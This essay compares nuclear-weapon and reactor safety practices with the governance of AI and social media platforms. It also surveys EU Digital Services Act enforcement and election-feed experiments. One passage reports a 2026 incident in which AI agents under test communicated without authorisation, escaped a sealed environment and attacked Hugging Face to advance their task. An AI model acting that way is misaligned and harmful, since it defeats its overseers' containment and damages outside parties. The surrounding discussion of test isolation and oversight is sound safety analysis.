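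In 1960 members of a congressional committee visited NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, in some cases guarded by a single American sentry. Two years later President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Under a separate two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or its launch controls. In a launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at nearly the same moment, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both.

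Other devices protect against accidents. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a government engineer who reviewed the case years later concluded that a single switch had prevented a full explosion. In newer weapons, "strong links" block the firing signal unless it follows a pattern that no accident is likely to produce. "Weak links" are parts that fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong links fail.

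The armed forces often put making sure that nuclear weapons would always work when ordered ahead of making sure that they could never be used without authorization. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, disliked codes that might stop a crew from retaliating. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that SAC for years set the code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines had no coded locks until the 1990s.

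Some people have proposed "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A study by Ding, which Hatz reviews, found that when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with rivals, sharing the more complex kinds required considerable trust because each side risked exposing secrets. An AI lock would also be of little use once a developer had published the model's weights, since users could remove it like any other safeguard.

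### The 1979 training-tape alarm

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the American–Canadian command that watches for attack, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

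A simulated attack got into NORAD's live warning system. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the same account. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. NORAD had been using the simulation software to test its computers when the simulated data inexplicably passed to the regular display, and its commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

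The alarm ended after about six minutes, when officials saw no launches in the raw data from satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust. This check worked because the satellite data did not depend on the computers that had gone wrong. Radars were a further check because they detect the missile itself rather than its heat.

According to the former defence secretary Robert Gates, an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm better, since that alarm began at 2.26 a.m., but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits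 the November one.

Soviet leaders read about the alarm in the press, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that there should be no errors in such matters. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate centre for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The auditors concluded that this kind of false alert should not happen again. But the warning system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, so many other faults were still possible.

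### The Petrov alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet warning bunker south of Moscow when its computers reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov judged that the alarm was false.

Petrov later explained that an American first strike would have involved a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing (Physics Today gives all three reasons). Petrov knew the satellite system's weaknesses better than most officers would have. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the system, and says it entered service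 in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused a satellite to give a false alarm. The designers had tried to prevent this by having the satellites view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space instead of the bright Earth. That night the satellite, the sun and the missile fields happened to line up in a way that defeated the precaution.

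The Soviet Union also put warning satellites in geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the Earth. Two satellites looking from different places are much less likely to both mistake the same reflection for a missile. Gizmodo says the 1983 alarm prompted this second fleet, but Forden and colleagues say only that false alarms may have been part of the reason. Their claim seems safer. By their account, a satellite has occupied the main geostationary position almost continuously since 1983, so engineers must have begun work on it before the alarm.

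Petrov, who is often credited with saving the world, had no power to launch anything. He reported to his superiors, and political leaders would have decided what to do. Blair thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Other specialists reply that the Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so a report of five missiles was unlikely to bring an immediate launch. Petrov's judgement mattered in either case, because his superiors would have had less reason to doubt the computer's report if he had passed it on as fact.

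Having two kinds of sensor helped again in January 1995, when Russian radars tracked a research rocket from Norway whose speed and altitude resembled those of a missile from an American submarine. Russia's satellites could show that no missiles had left their silos in the United States. By 2000 so many of these satellites had failed that the rest could watch for at most 17 hours a day, according to an American estimate that Forden and colleagues cite.

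### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He developed the idea from an accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Some pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down as it should, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that it had received the signal to close. The system was losing water through the valve, but the operators thought it had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

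None of these failures was remarkable by itself. Perrow was interested in how they combined, and he classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, with little chance to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely spread, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand. Reactors and nuclear forces are complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected that small failures would eventually combine faster than anyone could work out what was happening.

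Charles Perrow did not think better management could solve the problem of accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, while those of a tightly coupled system need to follow central instructions exactly, and no organisation can fully provide both. He wanted society to give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The leaders of these organisations put safety first, paid for backups and trained people constantly. They also gave junior staff the authority to act on problems. On a carrier, a low-ranking sailor who notices a hazard can stop the landings.

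In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the records of American nuclear forces. He expected this case to favour the optimists, because the armed forces had money, discipline and an apparently excellent record. He worked out what each theory predicted historians would find in the Cuban missile crisis, a bomber crash in 1968 and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, then compared the predictions with the documents. He found far more close calls than the optimists' theory implied.

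During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm rang the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them before they took off. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. This happened seventeen years before the 1979 alarm, so NORAD had time to learn that test tapes were dangerous.

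Sagan thought organisations learn poorly partly because an honest account of a failure can hurt the people who give it. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials preferred to blame the 1979–80 alarms on a cheap chip or somebody with the wrong tape rather than on the design of the command system. He also warned that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

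La Porte replied that his group had never claimed organisations could be perfect. An optimist can also point out that every alarm ended without an attack, because the checks worked. Officials disagreed in the same way about the alarms of June 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the United States had not been close to nuclear war and that, in a real sense, "the total system worked properly". But GAO officials later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

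The peaceful outcome doesn't show whether the system was safe or just lucky, because the record could look the same for decades either way. The recurrence of similar mistakes is more revealing, and on this point Sagan has the better evidence. But he did not show that a catastrophe was inevitable. Perrow's theory gives no date by which one should have happened, so years without one cannot refute it.

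### Safeguards that cause accidents

The June 1980 alarms began with a safety measure, a message NORAD constantly sent to other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty 46-cent chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s. SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff had no display of the messages they were sending, so they did not know what SAC was seeing.

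Within minutes the officers decided the data were false. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. An officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference of senior commanders to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically put the Pacific Command's airborne command post on alert, and the aircraft took off even though NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers the same way to find the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again.

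NORAD afterwards changed the line check to an ordinary test message and added a display of what it sent. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warnings with data direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises the question of how such checks would work with AI, and points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is right. Officers in 1980 could compare the computer's message with the sensor data, but if an AI system interpreted that data for all of them, they would need another way to see it for themselves.

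The bomber crash that Sagan studied also involved a safety measure. SAC kept a B-52 circling above the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the radar failed, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber on duty caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, or if the bomber had hit the radar, SAC would have seen much the same signs it expected at the start of a war.

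A little arithmetic shows why adding safeguards can eventually make a system less safe. Suppose one dangerous fault arises each year, each safeguard misses it one time in ten, and each safeguard also has one chance in a thousand per year of causing an accident itself. If the safeguards are independent, the yearly chance of an accident with *n* of them is roughly

0.1ⁿ + 0.001n.

| Safeguards | Accident because all miss the fault | Accident caused by a safeguard | Total |
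|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.501% |

The second safeguard helps a lot, and the fourth does slight harm. People may also take less care when they know others are checking, which would make each safeguard less effective than assumed in the table.

### How reactor operators policed one another

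The kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had already done so in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. Operators there were also misled at first but recovered in time. The reactor's manufacturer and the federal regulator knew about the incident, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island knew about it too.

In December 1979 the American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards and share this kind of information. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained why it worked. Three Mile Island had shown that an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public and the regulators against every plant, so a well-run company had a strong interest in how other companies ran theirs.

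INPO evaluates plants using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. Each team spends about two weeks watching people work and then grades the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential, which encourages people to be frank, but chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare. The industry's insurer has considered the grades when setting premiums.

Peer pressure alone did not always work. INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe criticism of its management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended partly on the NRC's power to close plants.

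Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and companies lost money whenever a reactor stopped. The system could still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

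### Showing safety before starting

A reactor's operator must satisfy the regulator before the reactor starts running. In the United States, the applicant submits an analysis of possible accidents and shows how the plant would withstand them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can demand changes, attach conditions to the licence or refuse it. It can therefore act before any harm occurs, instead of having to prove afterwards who caused it.

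Part of the analysis multiplies probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 2 per cent of the time. If losing all three would damage the core, this should happen with a yearly probability of

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002,

or once in 50,000 years. That is comfortably below the NRC's guideline of one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. But suppose that 1 per cent of the events that cut the power also disable both generators. The figure rises to about 0.0005, or once in 1,900 years. A shared cause of this kind led to the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

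Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to carry a similar burden of proof. Other writers in Hatz's review recommend a single regulator with deep technical expertise that would follow a system through development, testing and use. Stein and colleagues would let private auditors check a company's security and management but have a public body run the tests most important for safety.

They acknowledge that AI is harder to analyse than a reactor, because it works as a "black box" and people may disagree about what counts as safe. Someone applying for a reactor licence can start with known ways of losing cooling and decades of records on pumps and valves. No AI developer has a comparable list of how a new model might cause harm. The first AI licences would therefore have to rely more on tests and limits on use than on calculated probabilities. Tests might miss an unexpected combination of failures,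 but the safety analysis at Three Mile Island also missed one.

### Two digital accidents

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. This was another accident caused by a safeguard, since the software was meant to protect the computers. It had deep access to each machine, and the update reached nearly every customer at once, an extreme form of tight coupling. CrowdStrike responded by loosening the coupling. It began releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first.

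The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was more complex in Perrow's sense. OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment that was meant to be sealed. Rebecca Gibbons recounts in War on the Rocks that the agents communicated in ways nobody had authorised, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help with their task. The designers had thought the task was impossible and had not foreseen what a large group of agents could do together.

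NORAD's 1979 false alarm also came from a test that reached live systems, and NORAD responded by moving its tests to a separate site. Gibbons similarly calls for stricter security around AI test environments. Separation is harder with AI agents, though, because they can look for a way out of the test environment, unlike the recorded attack in NORAD's test.

### Guarded weapons and widely sold models

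Gibbons uses the American military's term "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Governments guard their weapons and try to prevent unauthorised use, while AI companies make money by distributing their models quickly and widely. She credits the companies with modest precautions, such as Anthropic's decision to share Claude Mythos 5 with trusted users first so they could fix security weaknesses. But she argues that if advanced models pose an existential threat, as some experts claim, developers should protect them as strictly as nuclear weapons, and she doubts this is possible once models have spread.

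Releasing an AI model widely has a safety benefit that wide access to nuclear weapons would not. Many users find faults that the company's own testers missed, and most of those faults do little damage. This is a good reason to release a model unless its first serious failure might be irreversible.

Gibbons also worries that company heads, like the president, have sole authority. Some members of Congress want to require a second person's agreement before any first use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons quotes a former colleague of Sam Altman's who did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button". She thinks corporate goodwill is not enough and wants rules and oversight that apply to every company.

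AI companies have less reason than presidents to let one person decide alone. The president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons largely because missiles could arrive within half an hour. A company that waits a week for a second approval may lose some sales, but it will still be able to act. An AI version of the two-person rule could require an independent safety officer or a regulator to agree before a release, and it would be most useful if that person's job did not depend on the chief executive.

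### Could AI companies have an INPO?

AI companies have some of the same reasons to cooperate that the utilities had. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict all of them. But a smaller failure might just send that company's customers to a rival. Most American utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so one company lost nothing by teaching another to run its reactor more safely. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and sharing what they know about a model's safety may reveal how they trained it.

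The utilities also had similar equipment and could agree on what counted as good operation. Unplanned shutdowns were easy to count. An AI company can count security incidents, but a rise might mean either that its models have become more dangerous or just that it is looking harder. INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which licensed the plants. AI companies in the United States have no federal licence to lose, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

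The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI pledged that month to admit resemble the NRC's resident inspectors more than INPO's visiting teams. Resident inspectors work at a plant every day and can see problems that managers might hide before a visit. But they report to a regulator and the operator cannot remove them, whereas the AI evaluators will enter with the companies' consent. For similar independence, the evaluators would need a contract that let them report serious problems to outsiders and barred the company from dismissing them for it.

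AI companies could copy one part of INPO without waiting for a regulator. Their evaluators could exchange descriptions of dangerous failures, leaving out how each model was built. If one company's agents found a way out of a test environment, the other companies could check their own test environments before the same thing happened to them. The operators at Three Mile Island might have checked the valve if somebody had told them about Davis-Besse.

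## Do nuclear lessons apply to social media and other digital platforms?

People who compare digital platforms with nuclear weapons usually fear either what social networks do to their users and to public life, or what governments can do to civilians by attacking the computer networks those civilians depend on. It helps to distinguish these dangers because a government can give orders to a company but not to another country's hackers.

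### A doomsday machine and an invisible bomb

In *Facebook is a Doomsday Machine*, an essay for The Atlantic, Adrienne LaFrance (2020) compares Facebook to a computer that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined in 1960. If its sensors detected an attack on American cities, the computer would set off enough nuclear weapons to kill everyone on Earth, and nobody could stop it. Kahn thought building it would be immoral because even a tiny risk of error was too great. LaFrance grants that Facebook cannot destroy a city in an instant, but she argues that it too is beyond control because it is too big for anyone to manage, including its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2020 it had 2.7 billion monthly users and about 15,000 moderators, or one for every 180,000 users. Its software promotes posts that provoke reactions, faster than moderators can deal with them. LaFrance quotes the internet scholar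 Ethan Zuckerman's guess that a social platform works best with between 20 and 20,000 people.

Her essay also contains evidence against its main claim. After the 2020 presidential election, Zuckerberg approved a change that showed people more posts from accurate news sources and fewer from extremely partisan ones, so the company could control its product when it chose to. According to a New York Times report that she cites, the company then found that showing fewer harmful posts made people use the site less, and it settled on a level that kept them coming back. That looks like a problem of motive, which a law can change in a company, whereas nobody could have bargained with Kahn's machine.

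In her *Nobel Lecture*, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa (2021) said that "an invisible atom bomb has exploded in our information ecosystem." She argued that platforms earn more by spreading lies mixed with anger. Without shared facts, she said, people cannot trust one another, and they lose the shared reality they need to govern themselves or deal with problems like climate change. In *Remarks by Maria Ressa*, Ressa (2023) conceded that disinformation had not killed 140,000 people at once, but said it was having the same impact.

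Ressa wanted the world to act as it did after Hiroshima, by creating institutions like the United Nations. But governments signed the UN Charter six weeks before Hiroshima, and the commission they created to deal with the bomb failed. Her practical proposals draw little on nuclear history. She wanted the United States to reform or repeal Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. She also wanted governments to outlaw business models that profit from hate, and to raise the share of foreign aid that goes to journalism from 0.3 to 1 per cent.

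### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) proposes a treaty to protect civilians from state hackers in peacetime, as the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects them in war. Governments would promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure such as power grids, and not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would also have to tell software makers about flaws they discovered instead of saving them for use as weapons. A new organisation, with a role like the IAEA's, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a commentary on the plan, adds that it included nonproliferation of cyberweapons and relied on shame to make states comply.

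Three months later, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that locked files on computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. It exploited a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for years, until somebody stole the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool. The episode supports Microsoft's demand that governments report flaws, though Microsoft would also have benefited from such reporting. But it makes nonproliferation look hopeless, because anyone could copy the published tool. Russian hackers used the tool the following month in an attack called NotPetya, which the White House said caused billions of dollars of damage.

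The comparison with the IAEA is also loose. The investigators Microsoft proposed would have no declared sites to visit and would start work after an attack, without access to the attacker's computers. Intelligence agencies would hold some of the best evidence and would not want to reveal how they got it. An international body might still convince neutral countries that would not trust an accusation from the United States. However, several governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, and Russia's cyberattacks continued. The IAEA's correct finding on North Korea had been just as ineffective. By the end of 2017 Microsoft was describing voluntary norms as a step towards its convention, which governments have not adopted.

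### What Nye expected

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had worked on nonproliferation in the US government, had already predicted that cyber treaties would be hard to get. Nye (2011) began *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* with the differences between nuclear and cyber threats. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas an intruder's code may sit unnoticed in a network for years. Criminals can cheaply rent thousands of hijacked computers but cannot easily get plutonium. Nye also denied that cyberattacks threaten human existence. He cited the analyst Martin Libicki, who said that a major nuclear war could return us to the Stone Age, while losing our computer networks could return us to the economy of the 1990s.

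Nye thought the useful comparison was in how governments learn. American and Soviet leaders separately concluded that nuclear war would be a disaster, but they took more than two decades to begin agreeing on limits to their own arsenals. Their first treaties, the test ban and the NPT, dealt with easier matters, fallout and other countries' weapons. He therefore expected cooperation on computer networks to begin with efforts against criminals and terrorists, whom most governments want to stop. He doubted that states could verify a treaty on cyberweapons, and feared that one would restrain law-abiding countries more than closed ones.

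States also disagreed about what counted as an attack. Americans saw Twitter and YouTube as matters of personal freedom, but the Chinese and Iranian governments saw them as weapons. This disagreement is a serious obstacle to the multilateral action Ressa wanted. A treaty against harmful content would have to define it, and authoritarian governments would ask for a definition that included criticism of them.

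In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, Nye (2017) warned that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misleading because it has to prevent every attack, while nobody expects to prevent every cyberattack. Governments can discourage some cyberattacks with better defences, norms that damage the reputation of attackers who break them, and economic ties that would make an attacker suffer too.

### Fifteen years of cyber norms

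In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Among other things, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime or knowingly let attackers use its territory. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms. That month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. The NotPetya cyberattack followed in 2017. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American power, water and transport networks in order to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied this.

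Cyber norms can survive some violations, as laws against theft do. No known cyberattack has caused deaths on the scale of a war, but it is hard to credit the norms for that, since states may be holding back because they fear retaliation or find such attacks difficult. Victims can still appeal to the norms as an agreed standard. UN members endorsed them again in 2021 and agreed in 2025 to set up a permanent forum to discuss them.

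China and the United States also promised each other in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Security companies saw Chinese intrusions fall for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. This roughly fits Nye's suggestion that states might limit espionage by tit for tat, without an enforceable treaty.

Nye's best prediction concerned criminals. The General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi the following October. It commits them to help one another collect electronic evidence. Human rights groups fear that some governments will use this help against dissidents. Nye was too hopeful about timing when he told The CyberWire that states generally take about twenty years to adjust to a disruptive technology. The web is now more than thirty years old, and governments still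 attack one another's civilian networks.

### What the election experiments found

Ressa and LaFrance both make testable claims about how platforms change people. The largest tests took place during the 2020 American election, when academics and staff at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, together changed what consenting users saw.

Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first instead of those the company's software would have picked. They spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Neither their political attitudes nor their hostility to the other party measurably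 changed.

Two related experiments had similar results. Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some people's feeds. Those people knew less about the news but were no less polarised. In a fourth study, Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. The people who left participated somewhat less in politics, mostly online, and their polarisation barely changed.

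These results are hard to reconcile with comparing social media to an atom bomb, but critics found a problem with how the study compared feeds. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in Science, which had also published the study, that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, including changes like the one LaFrance described. The control group's normal feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual. This criticism mainly undermines any claim that Facebook's usual software protects people from misinformation, but it also makes the experiment a weaker test of that software's effect on attitudes.

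The experiments also changed the feeds of a few thousand people while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. If Facebook had made the whole country angrier over ten years, moving one person to a different feed for three months might not undo it. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the work rigorous but thought it a poor model for future research because Meta decided what outsiders could study, an arrangement he called "independence by permission".

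### Newer evidence, and what averages miss

Later researchers have measured the effects of changing people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

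In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned users to either a chronological feed or an algorithmic one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on some issues in a conservative direction. Switching the other way did not have the reverse effect, apparently because users had started following conservative activists and kept seeing their posts. This suggests that platform harms can be hard to reverse, because the habits people form under one ranking rule may outlast it.

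All these effects are modest on average, but an average can hide rare, extreme effects. Suppose that Facebook drove one user in 100,000 to violence (an invented rate). An experiment with 20,000 people would include 0.2 cases on average, so it would probably find none, even though there would be 27,000 cases among 2.7 billion users.

Some evidence links social media to offline violence. Müller and Schwarz (2021) found that when hostility to refugees rose on German social media, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. The link largely disappeared during local internet outages and Facebook outages.

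### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh and killed thousands. Bouie writes in *Facebook Has Been a Disaster for the World* (2020) that the army had used Facebook for years to incite hatred against the Rohingya, and that the company did not admit until 2018 that it had failed to act.

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that senior generals should be investigated for genocide. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission's chairman told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", but the written report was more cautious and called for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. The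 army had already driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. It might well have attacked them in 2017 without Facebook, though perhaps with less public support.

A platform can contribute to a catastrophe, although nobody has established how much. Platforms are still not a hard-to-survive technology, because people had time to learn. In Myanmar, activists and researchers had been warning Facebook since 2013, when the company could still have hired more moderators who spoke Burmese. The information needed to correct the error was available, but Facebook had little reason to act on it in a small market.

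Evidence on children is also disputed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit by most American states, which had accused it of designing features that addicted children and of hiding its own research on the harm. The size of the settlement suggests that Meta feared losing in court, but the settlement is not a finding that the platforms harmed children.

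### Which nuclear instruments fit a platform?

Arms control transfers poorly to social media. It worked between governments that each owned weapons and could not be ordered to give them up. A social network is a company with offices and bank accounts, and a court can order it to change. There is also no equivalent of fissile material to restrict, since anyone can rent servers. Regulators don't need one, because a platform is powerful only if a great many people use it, which makes it easy to find.

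The rules for civilian reactors, which make the operator show that a plant is safe, are a better model for platforms. Applied in full, they would require a licence to open a social network, and governments have often used newspaper licensing to silence opponents. A regulator can reduce this danger by examining a platform's systems, such as how it ranks posts or handles complaints, without ruling on individual opinions. It can also let companies start operating without approval and require it only for particularly risky changes.

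Nye draws a further warning from nuclear power. The US government created the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the technology under civilian control, but the commission came to put promoting the industry ahead of regulating it. A platform regulator could also come to favor the industry it oversees, especially if most of its expert staff had worked for the companies or hoped to.

### The Digital Services Act

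The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed system of this kind. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, the companies that run them must assess the risks their services create, including illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. An independent auditor checks whether each company has met its obligations. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but may not link the fee to the result or keep the same firm for more than ten years.

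Companies must also give researchers access to public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers can request internal data. In principle, researchers no longer depend on the companies' permission, as Wagner worried they did. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which for Meta could exceed €12 billion.

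One part of the EU's Digital Services Act resembles a reactor licence because it requires a company to assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, but it had not submitted a risk assessment. The European Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok withdrew them from the whole EU in a case that took 105 days.

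Most cases have taken much longer. The Commission opened one against Meta in April 2024, partly over how hard it was to report illegal content. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users had to click between 11 and 20 times. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promise to reduce this to two clicks binding and gave it four months to comply, which puts the deadline almost three years after the case opened.

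By early December 2026 the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings that a company had broken the law, but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, and the shopping sites Temu and AliExpress €200 million and €550 million in 2026. In response to complaints that it is slow, the Commission says that its decisions must hold up in court and that its aim is to improve services, not to collect fines.

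The AliExpress case shows what a regulator can learn by checking a company's own account. AliExpress had judged its system for removing illegal goods by a single figure, but according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*, that figure did not properly measure whether such goods stayed off the site. When the Commission ran its own tests of the site, it found many illegal goods still circulating, some recommended to customers by the site's software. Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, reports that AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in safety.

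A company can report a risk without reducing it. Meta named scam advertising as a danger in each of its first four yearly reports on Facebook and Instagram, but the risk stayed much the same, according to the Commission's preliminary findings of 3 December. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone complained. That figure does not include the adverts Meta missed. If the Commission is right, four rounds of reports and audits did not force Meta to learn, though a fine might.

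Cases about how platforms affect their users' minds are at an earlier stage. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission objected to endless scrolling, autoplay video and other features of Instagram and Facebook that it considers addictive. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that in November it told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect". Both findings are preliminary and will probably be harder to defend than those in the shopping cases, because it is harder for an investigator to show that a feed made someone ill than to buy a dangerous toy.

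### Openness and political resistance

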